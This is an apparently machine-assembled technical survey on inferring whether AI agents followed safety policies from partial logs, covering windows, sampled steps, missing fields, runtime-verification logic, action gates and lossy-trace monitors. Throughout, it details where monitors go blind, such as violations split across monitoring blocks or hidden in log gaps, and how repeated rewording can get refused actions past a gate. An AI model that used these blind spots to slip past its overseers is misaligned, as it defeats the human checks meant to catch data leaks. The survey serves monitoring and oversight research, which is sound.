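# Inferring Whole-Episode Safety of AI Agents from Sampled or Partial Behaviour Traces

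## Episodes, traces and the ways a trace can be partial

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as opening files, running programs, querying databases and sending email, with little or no human direction. People who test or deploy agents want to know whether an agent kept to the rules during a piece of work. They usually rely on a log, and often they see only part of it. They may have the first hour of a job that is still running, a stretch from the middle, a few actions picked at random, or a log that names each tool but omits what the agent did with it. The problem is how much such a partial record can establish about the whole piece of work, especially when the record shows nothing wrong.

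*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) points out that harm rarely shows in a single tool call. A transfer can be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion because nobody approved it. A checker who lacks the earlier steps can see the harmful action and still find it ordinary.

### What happens in an episode and what the trace keeps

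An episode is one run of an agent on a task, from the first instruction to the last action. The model receives the instruction and calls a tool. The software around the model, known as the harness, executes the call and appends the result to the context, which is the text the model works from. The model then makes its next call using the longer context, and this loop repeats until the model returns a final answer. A step is one action of the agent, usually a tool call, together with its result.

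An episode's length depends on where one draws its boundary. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 logged sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median session contained 25 tool calls, and one session in a hundred contained 1,438 or more. But a session can contain many user requests, and the median request took two tool calls, while one in a hundred took 113 or more. For a rule about confidential data, the session is the safer unit because a file the agent read for one request normally stays in its context during the next.

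A trace is the recorded sequence of steps of an episode, complete or not. According to Zhu and colleagues, the logs that Claude Code and Codex write by default contain user messages, the agent's intermediate output, tool calls with their arguments, and tool results, all with timestamps. The logs also contain the model's reasoning, but in encrypted form. The encryption matters little for rules about actions, and Kekatos and colleagues leave reasoning out of their definition of a trace.

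These records can mislead a checker in two ways. First, a message labelled "user" may not come from a person. In the sessions behind *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds tests of agent behaviour from deployment traces, people wrote 74.8% of the "user" turns in Claude Code but only 30.8% of those in OpenClaw, another agent. The harness generated the rest, such as reminders and scheduled prompts, so a monitor that counts every "user" message as human approval will find approvals that nobody gave. Second, the trace can differ from the model's context. When the context nears the model's limit, the harness replaces older material with a summary, which Zhu and colleagues observed in 9.7% of sessions. Late in a long session, the context may therefore lack steps that are still in the log.

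Any part of a trace is a segment. A segment that starts at the first step is a prefix, and a run of consecutive steps anywhere is a window. A gap is made up of steps that happened but are missing from the record the checker reads.

### A policy, and an episode that breaks it

A policy is a stated rule that divides complete episodes into those that comply with it and those that violate it. Here, "safe" means that the episode complied with such a policy. This is a narrower claim than that the episode was harmless, since an agent can do damage that no rule covers.

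Suppose a document agent takes 200 steps on a job for a firm. At step 62 it reads a confidential file. At step 70 it summarises the file, and at step 77 it emails the summary to an address outside the firm. The other 197 steps are routine. The firm's policy forbids the agent from sending anything outside the firm after it has read a confidential file.

The violation consists of steps 62 and 77, in that order. No single step breaks the policy, because the agent may read confidential files as part of its job and may write to outsiders if it has not read such a file earlier in the episode. Step 70 shows how the content got out, but the policy does not depend on it, so the rule is blunt enough that an email about a lunch booking at step 77 would also break it. A finer rule, that no external message may contain confidential content, would follow the harm more closely but would be harder to check,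 because the monitor would have to compare the text of each email with the text of each file.

OpenAI has met the same difficulty in practice. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model for long-running tasks failed during internal use in ways that earlier evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and added monitoring of whole trajectories before it restored limited use. Many safety controls block or approve one action at a time, and OpenAI concedes that this is no longer enough to track where a run is heading when it lasts hours, days or weeks.

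### Five kinds of partial record

| Partial record | What the checker has | The 200-step episode in such a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix of an unfinished episode | Every step so far | Steps 1 to 76: a confidential read and no external send yet |
| Window | A run of consecutive steps | Steps 76 to 100: an external send, with nothing confidential before it |
| Sample of steps | Steps picked from across the episode | Possibly the email without the read, or neither |
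| Trace with fields or event types left out | A thinner description of the steps, or only some types of step | 200 tool names, with no file label and no recipient |
| Sample of whole episodes | Complete traces of some episodes | All 200 steps or none of them |

Prefixes arise when someone wants to intervene before the damage is done, because the rest of the episode has not happened yet. This can leave little time to act. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on agents from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text is used to try to hijack the agent, and checked them against five general rules. The rules triggered a warning before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the 1,931 successful attacks, only at that call in 17.7%, and not at all in 29.9%. When a warning came early, the median lead was one tool call. The rules also triggered warnings on 29.3% of benign runs, so many of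 the warnings would be hard to act on.

Windows come from a limit on how much a monitor can take in at once. A language model that reads transcripts has a maximum input length, and *Scanner Tools*, in Meridian Labs' documentation for the transcript scanner Inspect Scout, describes breaking a transcript into segments that fit. In March, Meridian Labs (2026) made this segmentation automatic and added functions that merge the results by majority or with another model call. Where the cuts fall can decide the outcome. If a monitor receives the document agent's episode in blocks of 50 steps, the block from 51 to 100 contains both the read and the email. In blocks of 25, the read falls into steps 51 to 75 and the email into steps 76 to 100. Each block complies on its own, and a merging function that receives two clean verdicts cannot detect that the episode contains both the read and the email.

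The clearest recent example of a sample of steps is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Customers build their own agents on Anthropic's Claude models through a programming interface, and Anthropic has no reliable way to link the separate requests it receives into sessions. It therefore drew 998,481 tool calls at random and used a classifier to analyse each one separately. The classifier also had the conversation history sent with the call, so an email at step 77 could come with a record of some earlier steps, but Anthropic could not reconstruct how actions combined into longer sequences. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product, but those sessions cover only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software engineering.

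Cost is another reason to sample. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) use the example of a bank whose agents handle new clients to argue that storing and processing every model call and tool call would be impractical, though they give no figure. They cite network security as a precedent, where operators began logging only a sample of packets, such as one in a thousand. This works well for estimating traffic, but it is less reliable for checking a policy that depends on two particular steps, because the sample may miss either one.

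Traces lose fields by design as well as by accident. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for software logs, covers agents in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. The version described here has the status "Development", and the conventions have since moved to their own repository. It says that logging software should record the name of each tool, but the arguments and result are opt-in. Instructions, user messages and model outputs are also left out by default. The reasons are size, storage cost and privacy, and for production systems the conventions recommend storing the content separately and putting a reference in the trace. Under the defaults, the document agent's trace shows a file tool running at step 62 and a mail tool at step 77, but the checker cannot tell from it that the file was confidential or that the recipient was outside the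 firm. For privacy, the public version of the coding logs that Zhu and colleagues collected also replaces the messages and tool texts with timestamps and character counts.

Even datasets built to study attacks on agents have such gaps. Kekatos and colleagues audited three of them and found that all three recorded the order of calls but no real timestamps, which makes it impossible to check a rule like "consent within the last 24 hours". The recipient or payee was identifiable in 38.8% of the AgentDojo runs and in 5.8% of the records in another dataset, R-Judge.

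A trace can also lack whole event types because different organisations keep different logs. Srikumar and Nguyen note that several parties would hold the bank's data without sharing it. In the running example, the file store might log the read and the mail gateway the delivery, so each log would contain only half of the violation even if it were perfect.

When there are too many episodes to keep, the usual solution is to keep a sample of whole episodes. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* distinguishes two methods. Head sampling decides at the start whether to keep a trace, typically from its identifier, and might keep 5% of all traces with no steps missing. Tail sampling waits until most or all of the trace has arrived and selects by content, such as keeping every trace with an error. Both methods save money. A head sample is random and can represent the traffic it came from, whereas a tail sample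 over-represents whatever its rule selects. A rule that selects traces with errors would miss the document agent, whose email was sent without one.

Researchers sample episodes too. *Trace2Eval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, drew 20,000 traces from online traffic between June and July 2026, taking roughly the same number from each day, so quiet days count as much as busy ones. Even where storage is not a constraint, reading time limits how many transcripts people can review. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, mentions thousands of transcripts from the institute's tests, each dozens of pages long.

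In practice, these kinds of partiality occur together. A firm that keeps 5% of its traces, records only the default fields, and has a model read the traces in blocks is dealing with three of them.

### Three questions about safety

People ask "was it safe?" of a partial record and may mean any of three things.

"Was this episode safe?" concerns a finished run. The answer is already fixed, and any doubt about it comes from the record. "Will it stay safe?" concerns a run still in progress. The best possible answer is a probability, since even a perfect record of the past leaves the future uncertain. "How often are such episodes unsafe?" concerns a population of runs, and its answer is a rate.

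The answers can differ for the same agent at the same moment. At step 76 the document agent has broken no rule, but it is more likely to break one than it was at step 61, because any external email from step 62 on is a violation. The violation rate across all the firm's episodes might be one in ten thousand, but that would not help the client whose file goes out at step 77. Reading this episode thoroughly would tell the firm almost nothing about that rate.

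A rate per step can also be mistaken for a rate per episode. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample appeared irreversible. At that rate, an episode of 200 calls would contain 1.6 irreversible calls on average. If these calls cluster in a few customers' agents, most episodes contain none, but if they are spread evenly, most long episodes contain at least one. The sample is not enough to tell which is true, because its calls are not linked to their sessions. Long-running agents also contribute more calls to the sample than short-running ones, as Anthropic warns.

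### Violated, satisfied, undecided

A monitor is a program, model or person that reads a trace and returns a verdict on a policy. Let *r* be the trace and *C*(*r*) the set of complete episodes that could have produced it. The verdict is "violated" if every episode in *C*(*r*) breaks the policy, "satisfied" if every episode complies, and "undecided" if some comply and others don't.

For the document agent, steps 62 and 77 are enough to show "violated", even if the other 198 steps are lost, provided that the record includes the file's label and the recipient. Steps 1 to 61 alone leave the policy undecided. A partial record can sometimes support "satisfied" too. If every outgoing email must pass through a gateway, and the gateway's complete log shows no external delivery during the episode, then the agent complied regardless of what it read, even though the log omits nearly everything it did.

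That conclusion depends on the log being complete. Which episodes belong in *C*(*r*) depends on how the record was produced, and someone who assumes that the log omits nothing will include fewer episodes than someone who allows for missing actions. Wrongly assuming that the log is complete can therefore change "undecided" to "satisfied" without any new evidence.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) uses a similar scheme for claims that cover many actions, such as the claim that every email with an attachment an agent sent outside a firm in March met a certain policy. One authenticated exception contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires evidence that the records captured every relevant action and that each one conformed. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record. The scheme adds a condition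 for violations that consist of failing to do something. The example policy requires a person's prior approval for each such email, and an email with no approval on file counts as a violation only if the file of approvals is complete for the period, since the approval may otherwise have been lost. Missing records can therefore cause false alarms as well as hide violations.

Monitors often have only two possible outputs. MonPoly, the program that Kekatos and colleagues used to check their rules, either reports a violation or reports nothing. The same empty output would mean "satisfied" on a complete trace of the document agent's work but "undecided" on steps 1 to 76.

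## What a violation-free segment proves in logic

The verdict on a partial record depends on which complete episodes could have produced it. Computer scientists studying long-running programs worked out the consequences decades ago for one kind of partial record, the beginning of a run that is still going on. Their results explain why a single bad step can prove that a run is unsafe, while thousands of good steps can leave its safety undecided.

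### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) describes a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A run that stops fits this definition if its final state is repeated forever.

A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Formally, *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning *u* such that *uv* is outside *P* for every continuation *v*. The bad thing therefore happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. The document agent's policy is a safety property. Once the agent has read the confidential file at step 62 and written to an outsider at step 77, nothing it does in steps 78 to 200 can make the episode compliant.

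A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually. Formally, *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning *u* has a continuation *v* such that *uv* is in *P*. Alpern and Schneider's examples include termination and the guarantee that every request for service is eventually met. A firm's rule that the agent must enter each confidential read in a register is similar, since the agent could always make a missing entry in its next step.

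Many rules combine a safety property with a liveness property. For example, a rule might require a manager to approve the job at some point and forbid the agent from sending anything outside the firm until then. The ban on sending before approval is a safety property, and the requirement that approval eventually arrives is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a checker can assess separately what a segment proves about each part.

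*Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider's 1986 follow-up, expresses the distinction through automata, machines that read a run in order and move between a finite number of internal states. An automaton for a safety property represents the bad thing as an undefined transition. It has no move for what it has just read, so it rejects the run whatever follows. The document agent's policy needs only two states, "no confidential read yet" and "confidential read has happened". An external send has a transition from the first state but none from the second. One bit of information about a compliant past is therefore enough to check what follows.

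In a finite agent episode, a violation counts as "fixed by a finite prefix" only if it would remain whatever further steps the agent took. Without this condition, every violation would count, because a complete episode is itself a finite sequence. An agent that stops without making the register entry has broken a rule, but one more step could have fulfilled it, so the rule is not a safety property.

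### Three verdicts on an unfinished run

In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007) applied this kind of reasoning to monitors. LTL, or linear temporal logic, is a notation for rules about the order of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Their version of LTL has three truth values, true, false and inconclusive, which correspond to the verdicts "satisfied", "violated" and "undecided" when the record is a prefix and the possible episodes are all its continuations.

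*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) calls a beginning that forces "true" a good prefix and one that forces "false" a bad prefix. It also notes that the scheme assumes the monitor has no information about the system. The monitor must therefore allow for every continuation, including ones the real system could never produce.

How the three verdicts work out depends on the form of the rule:

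| Rule for the document agent | While the episode runs | When it has ended |
|---|---|---|
| Never send anything outside after a confidential read | Violated once it happens, undecided until then | Satisfied if it never happened |
| Notify the manager at least once | Satisfied once it happens, undecided until then | Violated if it never happened |
| Enter every confidential read in the register afterwards | Undecided throughout | Satisfied or violated, depending on whether an entry is missing |

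A single violation of the first rule gives a final verdict, but compliant steps never do, however many there are, because the next step might complete a violation. A partial trace can't settle the register rule either way, because a missing entry may still arrive and a later read may go unregistered.

Because agent sessions end, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a form of LTL designed for finite traces. Its system, ContrAgent, turns each rule into an automaton that can check tool calls before they run or check a log afterwards. During a session, a rule stays undecided while the agent has yet to perform a duty it requires. When the session ends, the current verdict becomes final and an unperformed duty counts as a failure. Xiao and colleagues prove that for safety properties the live check and the log check find the same violations,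 provided the agent's environment met the rule's assumptions. For duties the two can differ, because the live check may not report a violation until the session ends.

It therefore matters whether a log is a finished trace or a prefix. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues against using logics of completed traces at run time because a monitor has only a prefix of a longer behaviour.

### Two episodes, one record

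The case against calling a clean prefix safe is an instance of a more general argument, which applies to any partial record:

1. Suppose that a safe episode *a* and an unsafe episode *b* would leave the same record *r*.
2. The monitor has only *r* and whatever it knew beforehand, so it behaves the same way in both cases. If it uses random numbers, it returns each verdict with the same probability in both.
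3. A sound monitor never returns "satisfied" for an unsafe episode, so it cannot return "satisfied" when *b* took place.
4. By step 2, it cannot return "satisfied" when *a* took place either.

The same reasoning rules out "violated", because a sound monitor never returns that verdict for a safe episode. Only "undecided" remains.

The argument holds however capable the monitor is. A simple text search and a language model far more capable than the agent face the same limit if they have the same record. If a better monitor notices a clue that a weaker one misses, the record was not really compatible with both episodes. A better monitor may also estimate more accurately which episode is more likely. That probability can be useful, but a sound monitor still can't report "satisfied" based on it.

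An observer can detect a hidden event only if it affects what the observer receives. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a system that emits the same visible signal at every step. In some runs a hidden error occurs without changing the signal, so observers cannot tell these runs from fault-free ones, however long they watch. If the system instead switches to a different signal two steps after the error, the observer can work out that the error occurred. In another version, the signal is missing at the step where the error occurs, and an observer who counts the steps can detect the error.

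Suppose the document agent's record covers only steps 1 to 76. In the actual episode, the agent emails its summary at step 77. In another possible episode, it files the summary on an internal drive after step 76 and contacts nobody outside the firm. Both episodes leave the same record, so the verdict at step 76 is "undecided". The verdict was also "undecided" at step 61, so it does not reflect the confidential read between those steps, although the automaton's state does.

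Now suppose the checker sees a window from step 65 to step 200 and knows that the episode is over. The window includes the external email at step 77 but does not show whether the agent had read a confidential file before step 65, assuming that the log of step 70 does not give the label of the file being summarised. The email broke the policy if that file was confidential, but the episode may have been safe if the file was ordinary and the agent had read no confidential files. The verdict is again "undecided", even though the window shows one of the two events that a violation requires.

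A different window from step 65, containing a confidential read followed by an external send, would prove a violation whatever came before. A window with no external send would still leave the episode undecided, because the agent might have read a confidential file at step 10 and emailed an outsider at step 20. The checker lacks the automaton's state at the start of the window, including whether the automaton has already rejected the run. The checker can instead carry each possible state forward, the method used for traces with gaps.

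### When a segment is enough

The argument no longer applies if the checker can rule out every unsafe episode that fits the record. The checker can do this in several ways, all of which require a fact about the episode or the system besides the clean steps.

The simplest condition is a complete trace of an episode that has ended. If the document agent had skipped the email and the log contained every step, one pass of the automaton would return "satisfied". With the email included, it returns "violated". Neither steps 1 to 76 nor the window from step 65 meets this condition. The checker also has to establish that the episode is over, which the last line of a log does not show. If the user can send another request while the confidential file is still in the agent's context, a log that stops at the agent's answer is only a prefix of the episode.

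A shorter segment is enough if every event the policy mentions is known to lie inside it. Suppose the firm made the confidential folder and the mail tool available only between steps 50 and 100. The window from 50 to 100 then determines the verdict, which here is "violated", and the other 149 steps are irrelevant. The window from step 65 does not meet this condition because it starts after the read. For this policy, a segment also proves compliance if it covers every occasion for an external send and contains no such send, as with the complete gateway log. Either way, the checker needs independent grounds for believing that nothing relevant happened elsewhere, and an auditor faces the same problem with missing log entries.

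Sometimes the policy can no longer be broken even though the run continues. In another of Bollig's examples, either an error or an all-clear appears, never both, and all later output is routine. An observer who has received the all-clear therefore knows that no error will follow. The document agent's policy can still be broken as long as the agent keeps its tools, because the agent can always read a confidential file and then write to an outsider. But suppose a policy only forbids external email before a manager's approval. If the approval arrives at step 40 and the agent has sent no external email by then, steps 1 to 40 prove compliance for the whole episode.

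Enforcement can also rule out future violations. If a gateway refuses external mail from any session that has opened a confidential file, and the agent has no other way to send anything outside, steps 1 to 76 are enough for a verdict of "satisfied". The agent may attempt the email at step 77, but the message won't leave. The same gateway would settle the verdict for the window from step 65 only if it had been working since step 1. A delivered external email would then be evidence that the agent had not opened a confidential file beforehand.

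*Predictive Varanus* (2026) formalises this use of knowledge about the system. Its monitor has a model of what the system can do and returns "satisfied" when every continuation the model allows satisfies the property. It also checks whether the run so far fits the model and rejects the run if it doesn't. That check can reveal an error in the model only after the run has departed from the model. If the document agent can run shell commands and upload data with a web request, but the model covers only the mail tool, the monitor will wrongly return "satisfied" at step 76.

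### Rules that compare several possible runs

A complete trace is enough to determine whether an episode complied with any policy that judges each episode on its own, but some requirements cannot be stated as such a policy. Suppose the firm replaces its blunt rule with a requirement that nothing outsiders receive may depend on the content of confidential files. The full log shows that the agent read a file about a planned takeover and then told a supplier that Tuesday's meeting would move to Thursday. The log does not show whether the file influenced that message, because that depends on what the agent would have written if the file had said something else, and that run never took place.

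Clarkson and Schneider named this class of requirements in *Hyperproperties* (2009). A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, whereas an ordinary property is a set of traces, so whether a system satisfies a hyperproperty depends on all of its possible traces taken together. Their examples are secure information flow and service-level agreements. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) adds requirements about knowledge and robustness.

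A tester can check for leaks by running the agent twice, changing only the confidential file, and comparing what outsiders receive. If the program is deterministic, any difference in what they receive proves a leak, but identical results prove only that switching between these two files had no effect. Language-model agents usually involve some randomness, so two runs can differ even with the same file, and the tester would have to compare many runs with each version.

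The firm can avoid the comparison by returning to its blunt rule, which it can check on a single trace. If the agent sends nothing outside the firm after a confidential read, no message can carry the file's content, though an outsider might still infer something from the silence. But the rule would also stop the agent from sending the message about the meeting.

### What remains undecidable with the code in hand

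So far the obstacle has been missing information. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) removes that obstacle by considering a gatekeeper that judges programs written by an AI assistant, knows the rule exactly, and can read all of the code and run it with no time limit. Pérez-Acle asks whether two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs, can both be complete if every entry needs a finite certificate that a machine can check.

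No rulebook can certify every safe program and no unsafe ones under the rule "never perform the forbidden operation". For any computation, one can write a program that runs it without performing the forbidden operation, then performs the operation only if the computation finishes. This program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. Such a rulebook would therefore identify every computation that runs forever, which Turing's work on the halting problem rules out. For example, a short program could search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden operation if it finds one. That program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

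It is easier to confirm that a program is unsafe than that it is safe. The gatekeeper runs the program until it performs the forbidden operation, and the number of steps serves as the certificate. Confidentiality, meaning that a program publishes the same output under two different secrets, is harder. No method can confirm every program that satisfies it or every program that violates it, because two outputs that match so far may differ later, and an output that seems to have stopped may only be slow.

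A second theorem shows that evidence can confirm a rule about visible behaviour exactly when some finite record of events, from a list that a machine can generate, establishes compliance that no later behaviour can revoke. A rule such as "publish a signed attestation before acting" can meet this condition, but a rule that the agent must never do something cannot. Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to require a visible act where they can.

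The proofs rely on classical results and are less surprising than the title may suggest. They also assume programs that can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory. The theorem concerns everything a program might ever do, so "never" can still be checked in the complete log of a finished episode. With a limit of *T* steps, the question becomes decidable because the gatekeeper can run the program for *T* steps. But a checker that is always right must use essentially all *T* steps on some programs, such as one that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

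Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs and found that 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any program length. A clean run of moderate length is therefore good evidence that a random program is safe, but much weaker evidence about a program whose author knows how long the test lasts. Pérez-Acle does not claim that his rates apply to deployed agents.

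The theorem does not rule out useful gates, because a gate does not have to classify every program. It needs a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing forbidden. Linux's verifier for kernel extensions works this way, admitting only programs it can prove safe and rejecting some safe ones. A gate can also intervene while the program runs. According to Pérez-Acle, Ray (2026) showed that a deterministic gate in front of an agent's tool calls can enforce safety policies, provided it can recognise which prefixes still comply. A duty to act is different, because an agent that fails to act makes no call for the gate to refuse.

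### Admitting an action on partial information

A gate often has to decide while part of the record is missing. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper, put numbers on the resulting trade-off. Consider an action that is acceptable in one situation and unacceptable in another. Let α be an upper limit on the probability that the gate admits something unacceptable in the bad situation, and β an upper limit on the probability that it refuses the acceptable action in the good one. Let δ measure how far the gate's information differs between the two situations, as the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 if the information has the same distribution in both and 1 if the gate can always tell them apart. Then

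α + β + δ ≥ 1.

In the good situation, the gate admits the action with probability at least 1 − β. The gate's information differs by at most δ between the two situations, so in the bad situation it admits the action with probability at least 1 − β − δ. Admitting the action there is an error, which has probability at most α, so 1 − β − δ ≤ α.

Such a gate could control the document agent's mail tool and receive only the steps from 65 on. If those steps look the same whether or not the agent read a confidential file earlier, δ is 0, and a gate that releases at most 1% of forbidden emails must hold back at least 99% of permitted ones. If step 70 contains a partial clue that raises δ to 0.6, the gate must still hold back at least 39% of permitted emails. More computing power does not change these limits, and more observation helps only if it makes the two situations easier to tell apart.

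Wan and colleagues describe three ways to keep a strict limit without resolving the ambiguity. For the document agent, the firm could make the bad situation impossible by designing the system so that sessions with external mail cannot open confidential files. It could limit the agent to actions that are acceptable in both situations, such as sending internal mail. Or the gate could switch to a fallback that the firm has already shown to be safe, such as holding the message for a person. A firm willing to accept some risk can also choose a larger α.

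Their paper also gives a positive guarantee. At each step, the gate works out a set of admissible actions, with a known limit on the probability that the set contains an unacceptable one. The probability of a violation over the whole run is then at most the sum of those limits plus the risk that the advance safety argument is wrong. The bound holds for any agent, including one trying to defeat the gate, provided that no action can bypass the gate and that the fallback has its own safety case.

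The limit has to cover the whole set of admissible actions, because an agent can try again after a refusal. Suppose a gate tests each proposal separately and admits 5% of bad ones. If its errors are independent, ten different bad proposals give a 40% chance that at least one gets through, and fifty give a 92% chance. An agent that keeps rewording a refused email could make that many attempts without intending to get around the rule.

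## Checking a trace that has gaps

Runtime verification means checking a running program against a formal rule, usually by running the policy automaton alongside the program. When a step is missing, the monitor lacks the input for its next transition. The crudest response is to ignore the gap and continue from the last known state. If the document agent's log lacks steps 61 to 63, this monitor misses the confidential read at step 62, so it passes the email at step 77.

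A monitor can avoid this mistake by tracking every state the automaton might be in. If the monitor also has a statistical model of how the program behaves, it can estimate how probable each state is.

### Keeping every possible state

For traces with gaps, it helps to give the document agent's automaton three states: "nothing read", "confidential file read" and "violated". The automaton never leaves "violated".

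The monitor stores a set of possible states instead of a single one. For each unseen step, it replaces the set with every state that some step could lead to from a state in the set. For a visible step, it applies the ordinary transition to each state in the set. If only "violated" is left, the verdict is "violated". If the episode has ended and the set doesn't contain "violated", the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise the episode is undecided.

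| Point in the episode | States the automaton could be in |
|---|---|
| After step 60 | Nothing read |
| After one unseen step | Nothing read, confidential file read |
| After two unseen steps | All three |
| After three unseen steps | All three |
| After the visible email at step 77 | Nothing read, violated |

The true state is always in the set, because the set initially contains it and every update includes the successors of all its members. So a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" is correct whatever happened in the gap. This holds even if someone chose which steps to delete, as long as the record shows where steps are missing and how many could be missing.

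However, the monitor often returns "undecided". Two unseen steps are enough to put all three states in the set, since the agent could have read a confidential file and then sent an email. No later step leads out of "violated", so the monitor can never return "satisfied" for this episode, even if all 137 remaining steps are visible and routine. For this policy, a gap of two steps has the same effect as a gap of 200. If the rule had more stages, the gap would have to be slightly longer to have this effect.

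The monitor can still detect a violation if a confidential read and then an external send are visible after the gap.

### What a damaged record can still reveal

*Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) extends this method to any loss that can be described in advance. This description, called a loss model, lists the original sequences of steps that could have produced each symbol in the damaged record. When the monitor reads a symbol, it moves to every state that any of those sequences could reach.

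A little information about a gap can make a large difference. Suppose the document agent's automaton is in "nothing read" when three steps go missing:

| What the record retains about the gap | States possible afterwards |
|---|---|
| Three steps are missing | All three |
| Three steps are missing, none of them an external send | Nothing read, confidential file read |
| Three steps are missing, none of them a confidential read | Nothing read |
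| One confidential read, one external send and one other step, in unknown order | Confidential file read, violated |

A firm that cannot afford to store every step could therefore store a count of each type of step instead. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, earlier researchers used such counts to compress traces for a slow network.

Missing fields are similar to missing steps. *Runtime Verification Under Access Restrictions* (Taleb, Khoury and Hallé) replaces an uncertain event with the set of events it might have been. A call to the mail tool with no recorded recipient becomes "internal or external send", and a call to the file tool with no recorded label becomes "confidential or ordinary read". *Runtime Verification for Timed Event Streams with Partial Information* (2019) applies the same idea to timestamped streams, where values may be imprecise or missing.

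A monitor that reads a missing field as "no" can reach a wrong verdict without any sign of error. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, point out that standard monitors for temporal logic treat a statement as false whenever the trace does not say it is true. They replace each statement with two, one recording that it is true and the other that it is false. If the trace contains neither, the monitor has no information about the statement. A file without a confidentiality label would then no longer count as an ordinary file.

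Kushwaha and colleagues prove that their monitor never raises a false alarm, a property they call completeness, and that no other monitor that reads the same record without false alarms can detect more violations. They also describe a monitor that raises an alarm whenever "violated" is in the set. This one never misses a violation, but for the document agent it would flag every episode with two consecutive missing steps.

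They tested their monitor on 26 programming rules, such as a ban on changing a collection while iterating over it. They generated random strings of events, removed some stretches and kept a count of the missing events. In the mildest setting, monitoring switched off with probability 0.1 at each event and stayed off for three events on average. The monitor detected roughly 60% to 95% of violations, depending on the rule. With a switch-off probability of 0.3 and an average gap of six events, the range fell to roughly 15% to 70%.

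These figures probably overstate how well the method would work for agents. In the random strings every event was equally likely, so forbidden sequences tended to recur, and the monitor could catch a later one after missing the first. Detection therefore rose with the length of the string. An agent may read a confidential file and send it out only once in 200 steps, and if the read falls into a gap, there may be no later violation for the monitor to catch.

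### Verdicts that lost steps cannot overturn

*Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces*, by Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister, presents an algorithm that identifies, before monitoring starts, which rules in linear temporal logic a monitor can soundly check when events are temporarily missing. The algorithm then builds a monitor for those rules. Kushwaha and colleagues note that this monitor recovers from a gap only when it observes an event that leads to the same state from every state the automaton might be in.

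The ban on external sends has no such event, because a forbidden email cannot be undone and so nothing leads out of "violated". The firm's register rule could have one, such as a single entry covering all the agent's confidential reads so far. After that entry, no read is outstanding, whatever the gap contained. Designers could build such resets into rules for agents with unreliable logs.

Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, in *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?*, call an individual verdict trustworthy if it is guaranteed to be correct despite a given kind of damage to the trace. If the document agent's log shows it reading a confidential file and then sending an external email, this proves a violation even if other steps are missing from the log. It doesn't prove one if records can arrive out of order, because the agent may have complied by sending the email before it read the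 file.

They also prove that if a verdict is trustworthy under one instance of a kind of damage, it is trustworthy under any number of instances. For these verdicts, the checker does not need to estimate how many steps are missing.

### Filling the gap with probabilities

The set-based monitor returns "undecided" whether a violation during a gap was very unlikely or almost certain. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) uses a statistical model of the program to distinguish such cases.

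The method uses a hidden Markov model, which treats the program as moving at random between internal states that can't be observed directly. At each step, the program produces an event whose probability depends on its current internal state. For an agent, the internal states might correspond to phases of work, such as gathering material and writing a report. They are separate from the states of the policy automaton, which only record how far the episode has progressed towards a violation.

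Let *A*(*i*, *j*) be the probability that the program moves from internal state *i* to *j*, and let *B*(*j*, *v*) be the probability that it produces event *v* in state *j*. The monitor keeps a weight *w*(*i*, *m*) for each combination of an internal state *i* and an automaton state *m*. When it reads a visible event *o*, it computes new weights:

*w*′(*j*, *n*) = *B*(*j*, *o*) × Σ *w*(*i*, *m*) × *A*(*i*, *j*)

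The sum covers every *i* and every automaton state *m* from which *o* leads to *n*. For an unseen step the event could have been anything, so the monitor allows for all of them:

*w*′(*j*, *n*) = Σ *w*(*i*, *m*) × *A*(*i*, *j*) × *p*(*j*, *m*, *n*)

The sum covers every *i* and *m*, and *p*(*j*, *m*, *n*) is the total probability, in internal state *j*, of the events that take the automaton from *m* to *n*. The monitor repeats this calculation for each missing step. If the gap's length is uncertain, the monitor does the calculation for each possible length and averages the results, weighting each by the probability of that length. If gaps could be anywhere, it allows for one at the start and after every visible event. The probability of a violation is the combined weight of the "violated" state divided by the total weight.

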